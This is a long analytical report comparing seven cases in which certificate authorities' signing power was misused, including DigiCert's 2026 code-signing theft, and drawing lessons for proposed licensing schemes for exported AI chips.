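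Between April 5 and April 14, outsiders sent DigiCert reports of malware signed with its certificates. DigiCert at first treated these as ordinary abuse reports, a natural mistake because criminals usually get code-signing certificates by deceiving a CA. In a question session that the CA/Browser Forum published in October 2025, a CA representative said that one main type of abuser was the shell company set up to obtain certificates and sign malware. Some wait to apply until they are old enough to avoid extra checks. A report about such a company gives a CA good reason to revoke the company's certificate, but little reason to inspect its own staff's computers.

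As more reports arrived, DigiCert's support team examined them more closely, and on April 14 the security team reopened its investigation and found the second infected computer. DigiCert had taken one day to find the first infection and 12 days to find the second. The first outside report had arrived on the third day after the attack began, so a search prompted by that report could have shortened the criminals' access by more than a week.

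### How a researcher found the certificates without a public log

CT covers only website certificates, and code signing has no equivalent public log. Participants at the CA/Browser Forum's session discussed an independent repository run through the police or computer emergency teams. The community had been looking for one, but nobody had clearly volunteered to operate it.

Researchers therefore have to work backward from malware. A signed program includes its certificate, so anyone who obtains a sample can read the publisher's name, the issuing CA and the serial number. Cert Graveyard is a public database of certificates that people have found on malware.

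Walton, who works for the security company Expel, had spent several years tracking one malware family through its certificates. Cert Graveyard had recorded 75 of them since 2024. In April 2026 (his post says 2025, evidently a slip), he noticed that the criminals had begun using DigiCert certificates, some of which named companies that had previously held valid code-signing certificates from DigiCert. Expel reported this to DigiCert, which then found the intrusion.

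Walton (2026) explains in *Reading the certificate leaves* that criminals mostly buy code-signing certificates from resellers, some of whom impersonate an organization and submit the same documents to several CAs. The companies in this case were established DigiCert customers. A reseller of this kind would not normally have certificates for a series of such customers, which suggested that somebody had stolen the certificates from the customers or from DigiCert itself.

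Walton attributes the theft to a group he calls CylindricalCanine, part of a larger Chinese cybercrime group known as GoldenEyeDog. Risky Bulletin had earlier reported that the malware was linked to GoldenEyeDog but that it was unclear who had broken into DigiCert. Expel bases its attribution on similarities in the malware and the group's methods, including its habit of sending support desks malware disguised as screenshots. This evidence leaves some doubt about the group's identity, but it supports DigiCert's account that the attack came from outside. Outsiders had much less independent evidence for checking Symantec's and Fina's explanations of their test certificates.

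Finding misused certificates by examining malware works best when criminals use the certificates heavily. Expel listed 2,616 files signed with 115 certificates that it attributes to GoldenEyeDog's teams, or about 23 files per certificate. If a thief signed only one program and sent it to one victim, researchers might never obtain a copy. Even in DigiCert's case, outside reports identified fewer than half of the certificates that the company eventually tied to the criminals.

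DigiCert's own records might have exposed the theft sooner. Its report links 27 certificates to seven internet addresses from which the criminals installed them, or about four per address. If those certificates belonged to different companies, a routine search for addresses used to install certificates for several unrelated customers could have raised an alarm without any malware samples.

A public log would have helped less here than it did with the certificates for google.com or 1.1.1.1, because DigiCert's customers had ordered these certificates themselves. A customer that found its name in a log would have seen roughly what it expected, unless it noticed that the certificate existed before anyone at the company had collected it. A log would still have let outsiders check DigiCert's count of the certificates.

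### How many certificates the criminals took and used

DigiCert revoked 60 certificates. It linked 27 of them to the criminals, 11 through outside reports that connected them to malware and 16 through its own investigation. It revoked the other 33 because the criminals might have seen their initialization codes. heise counted 61 certificates in DigiCert's published list, and the reason for the difference is unclear. The list covers organizations in 13 countries, mostly in Asia, and includes the computer makers Lenovo and Shuttle and the Chinese technology company Tencent.

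DigiCert's breakdown links only 11 of the 27 certificates to malware, the ones in the outside reports. The criminals obtained the other 16 but may not have used them all, although several reports, including NewMaxx's, state that they signed malware with all 27. According to DigiCert, as quoted by the training organization SANS, the criminals had obtained codes for a limited number of certificates, "few of which were then used to sign malware". That wording understates the damage, since outsiders found at least 11 of the certificates on malicious files.

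DigiCert revoked each certificate within 24 hours of identifying it and set the revocation date back to the day of issue. The date matters more for software than for websites because a software signature can include a timestamp showing when the publisher signed the program, and some systems continue to accept programs signed before the revocation date. If DigiCert had used the actual date of revocation, those systems might still have accepted malware that the criminals had already signed.

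The earlier date also meant that some computers might reject software that honest customers had signed with one of the 33 certificates revoked as a precaution. NewMaxx advised these customers to re-sign their programs with a new certificate and redistribute them.

Shorter certificate lifetimes would not have prevented much of the harm, because malware signed with the stolen certificates was circulating within days. DigiCert's *Moving to 459-day validity for public Code Signing certificates* announced that the maximum would fall from 39 months to 459 days in February 2026, two months before the attack. At the CA/Browser Forum's session, the CA representative had said that most abuse involved one-year certificates and that three-year ones almost never appeared in abuse cases.

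### Hiding the codes from support staff

DigiCert changed its software so that analysts who open a customer's account no longer see the initialization codes. The change covers the web pages and the interface that other programs use to retrieve data, on both its American and European platforms. If it had covered only the web pages, someone using an analyst's account might still have been able to retrieve the codes with a program.

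This fix separates duties that DigiCert should have separated from the start. One group of employees approves an order, the customer collects the certificate, and the support team can help without being able to do either. Unlike better monitoring software, the fix also protects against a dishonest analyst, because it removes a power the analyst did not need.

Requiring two people to approve each order would not have stopped the theft. The customers were real and had asked for their certificates, so a second reviewer would have had no reason to object. The theft was possible because DigiCert later released the certificate to anyone who had the code. NewMaxx recommends two-person control for support functions that can produce credentials. That could work for rare operations, but employees who approve many routine requests may stop looking at them closely, as CrossCert's managers did with Symantec's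 warnings. Hiding the codes is simpler and does not depend on anyone's attention.

In its report, DigiCert also blamed the chat system, which let the malicious file type through, and the uneven monitoring of staff computers. These weaknesses let the criminals take over a support computer, and the exposed codes then let them obtain a certificate in another company's name.

### Microsoft's response

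DigiCert reported the incident to Mozilla, but it was mainly Microsoft that decided which programs could run on Windows. Firefox's root store does not determine this. After the attack, heise checked Microsoft's list of trusted roots and found DigiCert's still on it. No root program is known to have penalized the company.

Microsoft briefly removed two DigiCert roots from some computers by mistake. An update to Defender, its antivirus program, identified them as malware and deleted them from the Windows root store. heise dates the update to April 30, while Airlock Digital's *When Certificate Trust Fails* gives May 3. On affected computers, secure connections to websites with DigiCert certificates failed. Hanspal (2026) wrote for DigiCert, in *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware*, that Microsoft had confirmed an error in its detection logic and that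 a further update should restore the certificates automatically.

heise doubted that the faulty update was connected to the theft, because it came almost two weeks after DigiCert had revoked the last certificate used for malware. Airlock Digital thought the two might be related. Microsoft named the supposed malware "Cerdigent", which looks like a play on DigiCert and makes a connection more plausible. Perhaps Microsoft was trying to detect programs signed with the stolen certificates and wrote a rule that also matched the roots.

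Even if that is true, Microsoft took the measure about four weeks after the attack began, long after outside researchers had seen the certificates in use and DigiCert had revoked them. In the Fina case, by contrast, Microsoft blocked the certificates before the CA revoked them.

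## What the cases show about detection, punishment and internal controls

The table compares the seven cases. Its column for first sanctions includes blocks on individual certificates, which protect users but cost the CA little.

| Case | Who used the signing power | Motive, as far as known | Time until discovery | Who discovered it | First sanction | Final outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
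| Trustwave, 2012 | A corporate customer with a subordinate CA | Trustwave: a sale. Customer: inspecting staff traffic | 10 months to nearly 2 years | Trustwave disclosed it | Mozilla blocked the subordinate CA | Kept its place in Mozilla's root store |
| CNNIC and MCS, 2015 | An engineer at MCS, through a firewall | Testing | 1 day | Google, apparently through key pinning | Browser makers blocked MCS's certificate | Chrome and Firefox stopped accepting new CNNIC certificates |
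| Symantec, 2015 | Symantec's testers and validation staff | Testing | Up to 2 days for google.com, over 6 years for the practice | Google, in CT logs | Google blocked the key | Compulsory logging |
| Symantec's partners, 2017 | CrossCert's staff and managers | Customer trials and convenience | 6 months for the example.com certificates | Andrew Ayer, in CT logs | Chrome and Firefox rejected the oldest certificates | Distrust of all Symantec's old systems, sale to DigiCert |
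| WoSign and StartCom, 2016 | The chief executive and staff | Serving customers after the SHA-1 ban | 6 to 8 months | Outside researchers and Mozilla | Apple rejected new certificates from a WoSign intermediate | Mozilla and Microsoft removed both companies' roots |
| Fina, 2024 to 2025 | Fina's staff | Testing | 18 months | A reader of public certificate records | Microsoft blocked the certificates | Not known to have lost Microsoft's trust |
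| DigiCert, 2026 | Criminals using support analysts' accounts | Signing malware | 12 days for the second infected computer | DigiCert, after outside reports | None known | Still trusted |

Four of the cases grew out of tests or trials, two out of commercial decisions and one out of a crime by outsiders.

### How the misuse came to light

In none of the seven cases did a CA's routine controls or its auditor find the problem first. Trustwave disclosed its sale voluntarily, but its managers had known about it from the start, so there was nothing to detect. DigiCert came closest, because its security team found one infected computer within a day but missed the other until outsiders had reported the malware.

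Famous cases are a poor guide to how often controls work, because a CA that catches its own mistake early rarely makes the news. In 2020, the CA Let's Encrypt found a bug in its CAA record checks through its own controls, according to Unmitigated Risk's *Exploring Requirements for Timelines Certificate Problem Reports and Revocations*.

CAs themselves reported few of the incidents in a larger collection. In *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI’s Known Incidents)*, Serrano, Hadan and Camp went through more than 1,300 reports, mostly from Mozilla's Bugzilla, and studied 379 incidents from 2001 to January 2019. CAs had reported 67 of these, about 18 percent. They had reported none of the 12 that involved what the study calls rogue certificates, the kind an impostor could use, and six of the 33 that produced or could have produced such certificates.

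The cause of an incident also affected whether the CA reported it. CAs reported 24 of the 91 incidents caused by software bugs, but only 5 of the 52 that came from a business decision or a test. A CA can admit to a bug without admitting that anyone chose to break a rule. Trustwave's disclosure was therefore unusual, and browser makers had some reason to reward it.

Self-reporting became much more common toward the end of the study. CAs reported 8 percent of the incidents in 2017, 31 percent in 2018 and 12 of the 22 in January 2019. Serrano and colleagues think CT and linting tools contributed, because a CA that expects outsiders to find an error in a public log has a reason to report it first. However, most of the errors these tools reveal are in a certificate's format. A linter can't detect that a correctly formatted certificate for example.com is unauthorized, because only the domain's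 owner knows whether anyone at the company ordered it.

This limitation helps explain why the logs worked so unevenly. Google found the google.com precertificate within two days because it was watching for its own names. CrossCert's and Fina's certificates were in the same kind of public log, but nobody looked at them closely for six and 18 months, respectively. In MCS's case, detection through key pinning took a day and did not require anyone to search, but pinning covered few domains.

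No single method would have exposed all seven cases. Owners watching for unauthorized certificates would not have exposed the WoSign or DigiCert cases, because customers had ordered those certificates. Researchers found them by comparing hundreds of certificates or after tracking one malware family for years.

In 2018, Chrome and Apple's products began requiring all new certificates to carry log timestamps, which closed one gap that the early cases had exposed. Firefox followed on desktop computers in 2025. These browsers would now reject imitation certificates from an appliance like the one at Trustwave's customer unless its operator published every one. The requirement does not protect programs that ignore timestamps, including much of the DNS software that could have relied on Fina's certificates.

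Auditors have been a source of incidents themselves. Serrano and colleagues counted 25 cases of wrong, misleading, late or missing audit reports, only one of which a CA had volunteered. They point to a conflict of interest: if an auditor reports severe failings, browsers may remove the CA, and the auditor then loses a client. They don't claim that auditors commonly hide failings for this reason.

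Even an honest reviewer who checks only samples will miss rare events. If Fina had included its test certificates in its quarterly reviews, the required 3 percent random sample would have had about a 31 percent chance of including at least one of the twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1. The reviewer would still have had to know that the address belonged to Cloudflare.

### From blocking one certificate to removing a CA

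Browser makers have used at least six measures against CAs, listed here from mildest to most severe:

1. Blocking one certificate or subordinate CA, as in the cases of Trustwave, MCS and Fina.
2. Imposing conditions, such as the compulsory logging and new assessment that Google demanded from Symantec in 2015.
3. Accepting the CA's certificates only for certain domains, which Mozilla did to the French agency ANSSI after an incident in 2013.
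4. Rejecting new certificates after a cutoff date but accepting older ones, as Firefox did with CNNIC, WoSign and StartCom.
5. Rejecting the older certificates too, in stages, as Chrome and Firefox did with Symantec.
6. Removing the CA's roots without a grace period, as browser makers did with DigiNotar in 2011.

A cutoff can later become a full removal. Mozilla stopped accepting new CNNIC certificates in April 2015 but did not remove CNNIC's roots until July 2017. In *Tracing Your Roots*, Ma, Austgen and colleagues (2021) compared the histories of ten root stores and classed six of Mozilla's removals since 2010 as urgent: DigiNotar, CNNIC, WoSign, StartCom, the Venezuelan CA Procert and the French CA Certinomis. They put Symantec in a less urgent group.

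Other root programs often acted much earlier or later than Mozilla. Apple removed CNNIC's roots by the end of June 2015 but kept accepting a list of 1,429 existing certificates. Microsoft kept CNNIC's roots until February 2020, almost five years after the MCS incident, and in 2021 it still trusted Certinomis, more than 600 days after Mozilla had removed it. But Microsoft dropped WoSign and StartCom about two months before Mozilla removed their roots.

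The Certinomis case also shows that one CA can undo another's punishment. After browsers distrusted StartCom, Certinomis signed a certificate for one of StartCom's roots, so browsers that trusted Certinomis could accept StartCom's certificates again. According to Ma and colleagues, Certinomis took 111 days to disclose this.

Many systems copy Mozilla's list of roots but can't copy its finer restrictions. Debian, a version of Linux, could only trust a root fully or not at all. When Mozilla added cutoff dates for twelve Symantec roots to its library in 2020, Debian removed eleven of them. Some programs stopped working, including one for installing software packages, and Debian restored the roots after users complained. Christo Wilson of Northeastern University and his co-authors propose attaching a small program to each root certificate that specifies what the root may do. Mozilla or Google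 could then distribute the restriction along with the root.

Since 2024, Google has imposed cutoffs on CAs that had not been caught in a single dramatic incident. It cited a pattern of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. Chrome rejects certificates from Entrust's roots if their first log timestamp is later than November 11, 2024, and applies the same rule to Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock with a cutoff at the end of July 2025. Because Chrome checks the log's timestamp instead of the date the CA writes on the certificate, a CA can't evade the cutoff by backdating, as WoSign might have done.

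Certificates issued before these cutoffs could last at most 398 days, so the last of them had expired by early September 2026. By then, Chrome had in effect stopped accepting website certificates from the affected roots, without breaking any site that replaced its certificate on time. The same process will take less than seven weeks once the maximum lifetime falls to 47 days in March 2029.

### Whether harm, honesty or size explains the punishment

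The harm done with the certificates explains little about which authorities were punished. DigiCert's is the only one of the seven cases in which people demonstrably used the certificates to attack others, and no root program is known to have punished the company. CNNIC and Symantec lost browsers' trust even though nobody had shown that their certificates were used against anyone. DigiNotar's swift removal is consistent with punishment for harm, but intruders had also gained the ability to sign certificates in its name, so users had no reason to believe that any of its certificates were genuine.

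Potential harm doesn't explain the punishments any better. Trustwave and CNNIC had each given another company the power to sign certificates for any domain. Trustwave's customer had used this power to read people's traffic for months, while a firewall at CNNIC's customer, MCS, had used it in a lab for a few days. Mozilla continued to trust Trustwave but stopped accepting new certificates from CNNIC.

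Honesty after discovery better explains the punishments. Trustwave and DigiCert disclosed what had happened and remained trusted. WoSign denied backdating certificates and buying StartCom, and lost browsers' trust. Symantec kept revising its account of the 2015 certificates and at first received only conditions, but two years later Google no longer had confidence in it. CNNIC is the exception, because it told Mozilla about the MCS certificate on the day it revoked the certificate and was still punished. Its prompt disclosure mattered less than its earlier assurance to Mozilla that it did not issue subordinate CAs to third parties, which it then knowingly did. SSLMate, which keeps a list of CA failures, calls that issuance willful.

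Root programs therefore seem to punish CAs whose statements they can no longer rely on. They see very little of what happens inside a CA, so they depend on its practice statement, its audit reports and its answers to their questions. Google's decision to reject new Entrust certificates fits this explanation too, because Google cited promises that Entrust had not kept. But honesty is hard to measure fairly. Investigators scrutinized WoSign's answers far more closely than anyone checked Trustwave's description of its customer.

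A CA's size affected how quickly browsers acted and how much warning customers received. Browsers eventually stopped trusting Symantec despite its size, but its customers had more than a year to replace their certificates. CNNIC had less than two weeks between Google's discovery and the cutoff. Serrano and colleagues note that a browser maker that is the only one to remove a CA may lose users when sites stop working, so a CA might continue its bad practices as long as browser makers disagree. This danger is greater with a large CA, which may be why Mozilla wanted to follow Google's timetable for Symantec.

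The incident counts can also make large CAs look favored. Comodo had eight of the 33 incidents involving actual or potential rogue certificates, more than any other CA, yet browsers continued to trust it, while WoSign lost their trust after five. Removing Comodo would have been very disruptive: in March 2019, by then renamed Sectigo, it had about 28 million unexpired certificates in the logs that the study used. But Comodo had also issued far more certificates than WoSign, which gave it more chances to make mistakes, and the study does not report similar deception by Comodo. The counts alone don't show which of these differences explains the outcomes.

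The size explanation does not fit Fina well. Fina had about 200 current certificates, so removing it would disturb few websites, but Microsoft is not known to have removed it. Purushothaman, Thompson and Abdou (2022), in *Position Paper*, found roots from 133 organizations in Microsoft's store, 69 of which appeared in neither Apple's nor Mozilla's. Of the roughly 585,600 website and other end-user certificates in their sample that Microsoft trusted, only 26 depended on Microsoft alone. This suggests Microsoft could drop many small CAs without much effect on public websites, though some may serve government offices or private networks that researchers can't see.

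The punishment may therefore depend as much on which root program decides as on what the CA did. Mozilla and Google led the investigations of CNNIC, Symantec and WoSign, while Fina and DigiCert's code-signing business depended mainly on Microsoft. The rules also became stricter after 2012, so CNNIC had received warnings that Trustwave had not. Seven cases are too few to say how much each factor contributed.

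### How the famous cases mislead

A reader who knew only these seven cases would overestimate how often CAs deliberately break rules and how often browsers remove them. The largest group in the study by Serrano and colleagues, 146 of the 379 incidents, concerned certificate fields that broke the Baseline Requirements. Actual and possible rogue certificates accounted for only 30 in the same classification, or about 8 percent. (The study's group of 33 includes a few more incidents than this classification.)

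The study attributes 15 of those 33 incidents to inadequate checks on applicants, nine to software bugs, five to poor security, only three to business decisions or tests, and one to a misunderstanding of the rules. These figures probably understate the role of insiders, because an incident could have more than one cause. CrossCert's case, for example, involved inadequate checks, a trial offer and managers who overrode warnings.

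Incidents lead to removal much less often than the famous cases suggest. The study found incidents at more than 70 root CAs, but Mozilla urgently removed only six between 2010 and 2021. Usually the CA corrects the error, revokes the certificates and explains what happened on Bugzilla.

The data are biased because most come from Bugzilla, Mozilla's bug tracker. CAs that only Microsoft trusts, such as Fina, have had less reason to report there. A CA that reports its own mistakes may also look worse than one that hides them. Abbott's *PKI incident reporting trends* describes a later collection with 597 reports from Bugzilla, but adding more public reports does not remove this bias.

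The public data may therefore overstate the share of harmless formatting errors, which anyone can find by running a linter over a log. Unauthorized certificates are harder to recognize, and CAs have been less willing to report them. The true share of serious misuse could be higher than 8 percent, but nobody can estimate by how much.

### Two-person control and separate test systems

Two-person control would have done little to prevent these certificates. Symantec already required its validation team to approve EV test certificates, and the team approved one for google.com. At CrossCert, managers had to approve overrides of the "test" flag, and they did so about a hundred times. WoSign's chief executive approved the Tyro certificates, so a second employee could have stopped them only by refusing the boss.

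Trustwave's sale was a company decision, so more internal approvals would have made little difference. CNNIC also issued MCS's certificate on purpose. At DigiCert, other staff had already approved the stolen orders. Another approval might have helped only at Fina, where a second person could have recognized Cloudflare's address if they had read the request.

The cases show that two-person control fails when the second person assumes that a colleague must have a good reason, approves too many requests to read them, or reports to the person who made the request. They do not prove that the control is useless, because when a colleague refuses a dishonest request, no certificate is issued and outsiders never hear about it.

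Separate test systems would have helped more. If Symantec and Fina had used a test CA whose root no browser trusts, their certificates would have been harmless to the public. CNNIC could also have let MCS practice with a private root before giving it a certificate that browsers trusted. A test root would not have served CrossCert's trial customers, who wanted to find out whether devices recognized Symantec's real roots. Symantec could have given them a test site on a domain it owned.

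A separate test system works only if staff can't switch to the production system when the test system is inconvenient, so a CA must also restrict what the production system accepts.

### Checks that staff cannot override

Software that refused to sign a certificate until it had confirmed control of the domain or address would probably have stopped Symantec's testers, CrossCert and Fina, regardless of anyone's intentions or attention. But a small error can defeat such a check. In Symantec's first attempt, the software ran it after signing.

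CNNIC needed another kind of fixed limit, a list of MCS's own domains written into the subordinate CA's certificate. Browsers that enforce such limits would have rejected MCS's certificate for a Google domain, even though the key was on MCS's premises. Trustwave could have restricted its customer in the same way, but the appliance would then have been useless for intercepting traffic to other companies' sites.

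DigiCert's equivalent was to stop showing the codes to support analysts. A domain check would not have helped because code-signing certificates do not name domains, and DigiCert had properly approved the customers' orders.

None of these measures would have stopped WoSign, because its managers controlled the software and could have removed any check. Only a restriction enforced outside the company, such as a browser comparing certificates' start dates with log timestamps, could have stopped them.

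### What domain owners can do with CAA

Until 2017, CAs did not have to check CAA records, in which domain owners list the CAs they allow. If the rule had applied earlier and Google had published a record that excluded Symantec, a mandatory check in Symantec's software could have stopped the google.com precertificate. The check would also have had to cover the testing tool, which skipped other controls.

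CAA might not have stopped CrossCert even if Symantec and the domain's owner had both used it correctly. A CAA record names a CA by a domain such as digicert.com, and that name also covers anyone acting with the CA's explicit authority. Fotouhi Tehrani and colleagues give the example of the German bank DKB, which has its own CA run by DigiCert. DKB has no separate name to put in its records, so when it authorizes its own CA, it also authorizes DigiCert's other brands. Similarly, an owner who had authorized Symantec could not have excluded CrossCert, its South Korean partner.

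The interception appliances at Trustwave's customer and MCS would not have looked up CAA records before making a certificate. CAA covers domain names and not IP addresses, so it would not have stopped Fina's certificates for IP addresses. It would not have stopped WoSign's backdating either, because the customers wanted those certificates. CAA also has no role in code signing. At best, it might have prevented some certificates in two of the seven cases.

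Domain owners also make mistakes when they write CAA records. The CAA study tested about 4.6 million certificates from two weeks in June 2024. It found 1,319 domains whose records contained the same malformed name for Let's Encrypt, apparently because owners had copied it from one another. The owners of two domains had misspelled the tag "issue" with an extra "s". A CA ignores a tag it does not recognize unless the record marks it as critical, so these owners had allowed any CA to issue certificates when they meant to allow only Let's Encrypt.

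CAs can also misread CAA records. Fotouhi Tehrani and colleagues reported one such error to GoDaddy. It had treated itself as authorized because of a record for wildcard certificates, although another record excluded it. Serrano and colleagues had earlier counted 14 incidents in which CAs issued certificates that violated CAA, 12 of them in 2017, the year the checks became compulsory. Software bugs caused nine of the incidents. CAA mainly protects against honest mistakes by a CA the domain owner has never chosen.

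### How much shorter lifetimes would have helped

The maximum lifetime of a website certificate has been 200 days since March 2026 and will fall to 47 days in March 2029. If the 47-day limit had applied in 2016, any certificate that CrossCert issued before December of that year would have expired before Andrew Ayer's report.

The same limit would have made little difference for Fina. Its staff kept issuing new certificates for 1.1.1.1, so another was often valid when an earlier one would have expired. By the dates in Cloudflare's timeline, at least one certificate would have been valid on about 137 days instead of 144. A lifetime limit is much less effective against repeated issuance than against an isolated certificate.

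The limit on certificate lifetimes would not have hindered Trustwave's customer, because an interception appliance can make a new certificate for every visit. MCS's certificate was already due to expire after about two weeks, and the google.com precertificate after one day. DigiCert's code-signing certificates have a separate limit of 459 days, and the criminals had signed malware within days.

Shorter certificate lifetimes also limit how far a CA can backdate a certificate and still have it work, as WoSign's case illustrates. A certificate's lifetime starts on the date written in it, even if that date is false. With a 47-day limit, a certificate dated December 20, 2015, would have expired on about February 5, 2016, so StartCom could not have supplied Tyro with a working one in June.

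### Why the lack of a bribery case proves little

None of the seven cases involved a proven bribe or an employee shown to have knowingly helped an attacker. Serrano and colleagues' list of causes also has no category for bribed or malicious employees. Both findings are weak evidence that such cases do not happen.

The study classifies incidents by the causes stated in public reports. An employee who accepts money to approve a false application can leave the same record as one who checks carelessly. The study would probably list both cases under inadequate checks, which caused almost half of the incidents involving actual or potential rogue certificates. For another 35 of the 379 incidents, it found too little information to identify a cause.

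A CA that discovered a bribe would also have reasons to keep quiet. It could dismiss the employee, revoke the certificate and describe the problem as a failure to follow procedure, which would be true but incomplete. When Symantec dismissed employees after the google.com tests, for example, the public had no way to examine what each person had done or why, although no evidence suggests bribery in that case.

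A careful attacker would need very few certificates. Until 2018, a CA employee could issue an ordinary website certificate without logging it, and browsers would accept it. If the attacker used it against only one victim, researchers scanning public websites would never see it. Chrome now requires log timestamps, but a false certificate from the victim's usual CA could look like a renewal to anyone checking the logs. Code signing still has no equivalent public log.

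Bribery may really be rare. Attackers have cheaper methods, such as fooling a domain check, and criminals can buy code-signing certificates from dishonest resellers. A bribed employee could also expose the attacker later, and anyone who captures the false certificate can see which CA signed it. If bribed employees had supplied certificates on a large scale, the victims or researchers would probably have found some of them. The public record is much weaker evidence on whether an employee has ever sold a single certificate to someone who used it once.

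## What the precedent means for AI chip licenses

Several policy proposals use "AI chip license" to mean a signed message that an AI chip needs in order to run, or to run at full capacity. An employee with access to the signing system could switch on chips that a government meant to keep off, much as a CA employee can issue a certificate for a domain without its owner's permission.

The proposals exist because chips are hard to control after they are sold. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have moved some there anyway. A smuggled chip that needed a fresh license every few weeks would soon stop working.

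### How a licensed chip would work

Two reports from January 2024 set out the idea, one from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and one from the research organization RAND. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed a security module that would block a data center chip unless it held a current key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adopts the RAND report's three-part division: licenses, meters that record how much work a chip has done, and throttling that slows or stops it.

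*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a license design that existing chips might receive through an update to their firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. Each license is a small file containing one device's ID, a license number and a number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. A regulator signs the file with its private key, and the firmware contains the matching public key.

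When the chip starts, the firmware looks for a stored license and checks that the device ID is the chip's own, the license number is higher than any the chip has used, the number of cycles is reasonable, and the signature is valid. If the license passes, the firmware records its number, so that the owner can't use it twice, and adds the cycles to a meter. The meter counts down as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives another license.

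Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under eight days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because its owner can email the regulator a list of device IDs and load the licenses by hand.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes moving the license check from the firmware into the chip's circuits. Each of thousands of small security blocks would control an essential function and need its own license. A block would generate a random number (a nonce) and accept only a license signed for that number. An attacker who disabled a few blocks would gain nothing, because the others would still stop the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of NVIDIA's H100 AI chip.

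The most ambitious plans are for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which so far exist only as a concept. The British research agency ARIA commissioned an overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a flexHEG as a tamper-proof box that holds the chip and a small supervisor processor, which monitors every instruction and data transfer. The regulator could change the rules without changing the hardware, and *flex HEGs memo* (2024) includes compliance with a licensing scheme as a possible rule.

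### What existed by December 2026

Chips that check signatures are already common. With secure boot, a standard feature of personal computers, a machine won't start unless its firmware has a valid signature. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* also gives a commercial example, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licenses to unlock certain chip functions. Petrie inferred from NVIDIA's documents that the H100 already had the security features his firmware design needed.

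These systems mostly face customers with little reason to attack them, whereas a smuggler with a warehouse of expensive chips has both a strong motive and physical access. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough. No chipmaker appears to have released an AI chip that stops working without a regulator's license.

Chipmakers have begun to track locations instead. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialize in AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool covers more than 100,000 data center chips and lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that a program on the customer's server collects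 read-only data and sends it to an NVIDIA service. On the two newest generations of chips, the tool also provides cryptographic evidence that the parts are genuine. Fleet Intelligence can show that a chip has moved or stopped reporting, but its monitoring is read-only and does not switch the chip off.

US lawmakers have also focused on location. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would have required location verification on exported AI chips within 180 days. A House committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's staff had told him they could track chips, though they never put this in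 writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

In June, Huizenga (2026) offered a version of the act for the annual defense bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a mechanism that shows whether somebody has illegally diverted an exported chip. Acceptable mechanisms include on-site audits, statements from trusted companies, and location checks in which the chip answers signals from a trusted server. The amendment expressly does not direct the department to require a "kill switch" or any other mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, and it does not apply to chips inside the United States.

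The act would therefore not create AI chip licenses, but it would leave the department's other export powers intact. As of early December 2026, it was not yet law. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the defense bill with minimal changes, but Congress still had to pass that bill.

### Matching the parts

The comparison between certificates and chip licenses is an inference from how the two systems work and is not part of the proposals. Most parts of one system have a counterpart in the other, but each match is imperfect.

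| Website certificates | AI chip licenses | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| CA | License issuer, either a regulator or the chipmaker | Browsers trust many CAs, but a chip might accept only one issuer |
| Certificate for a domain | License for a device ID | Every visitor to a site receives its certificate, but only the chip needs the license |
| Browser | Firmware or security blocks | Browsers update online, but a chip may stay offline |
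| Root store | Issuer's public key inside the chip | The owner may refuse to install a new key, or the chip may have no way to accept one |
| Domain owner | Regulator that approves chip owners | The regulator may also be the issuer |

A domain owner consents to certificates for its domain and can recognize one that nobody ordered. A regulator that approves chip owners can do the same for licenses, because it knows which chips it has approved. In Petrie's 2024 design, however, the regulator also holds the signing key, so an insider who issued a false license would work for the same organization that is supposed to notice it.

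Petrie would not let chipmakers approve licenses because they have conflicts of interest, such as wanting to avoid bad publicity from denying them. CAs have a similar conflict because they earn money from the applicants they check, which can lead to sales like Trustwave's. Petrie would still let chipmakers distribute approved licenses from their servers. This would give the chipmakers a second record of regular licenses, but a dishonest official could bypass the servers by emailing a false license to a smuggler.

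Chipmakers would also hold a key for signing firmware. Petrie warns that one of their employees could add a back door to the firmware or sign a modified version. Such firmware could ignore the license check on every chip that accepts it, so a smuggler would not need false licenses. The firmware would resemble the unrestricted subordinate CA that CNNIC gave MCS, because a single signature would allow unlimited unauthorized uses. Protecting the license key would therefore do little good if the firmware key were easier to misuse.

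Neither key controls who uses an approved chip. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes Chinese companies that rent computing power from overseas data centers. The chips in those centers could hold valid licenses and be where the regulator expects them. Certificates have a similar limit, since they confirm a site's name but not its owner's honesty.

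### A false license that its holder wants to keep

Google wanted to find false certificates for google.com and had the means to look for them. But the holder of a false chip license will not complain, because the holder has paid for it or at least profits from it.

Most of the methods that exposed the certificate cases would also not work for chip licenses, because they relied on public logs, a browser with an internet connection or malware sent to victims. A chip license can stay inside one building, on a machine with no network connection, and the chip will accept it without reporting its use.

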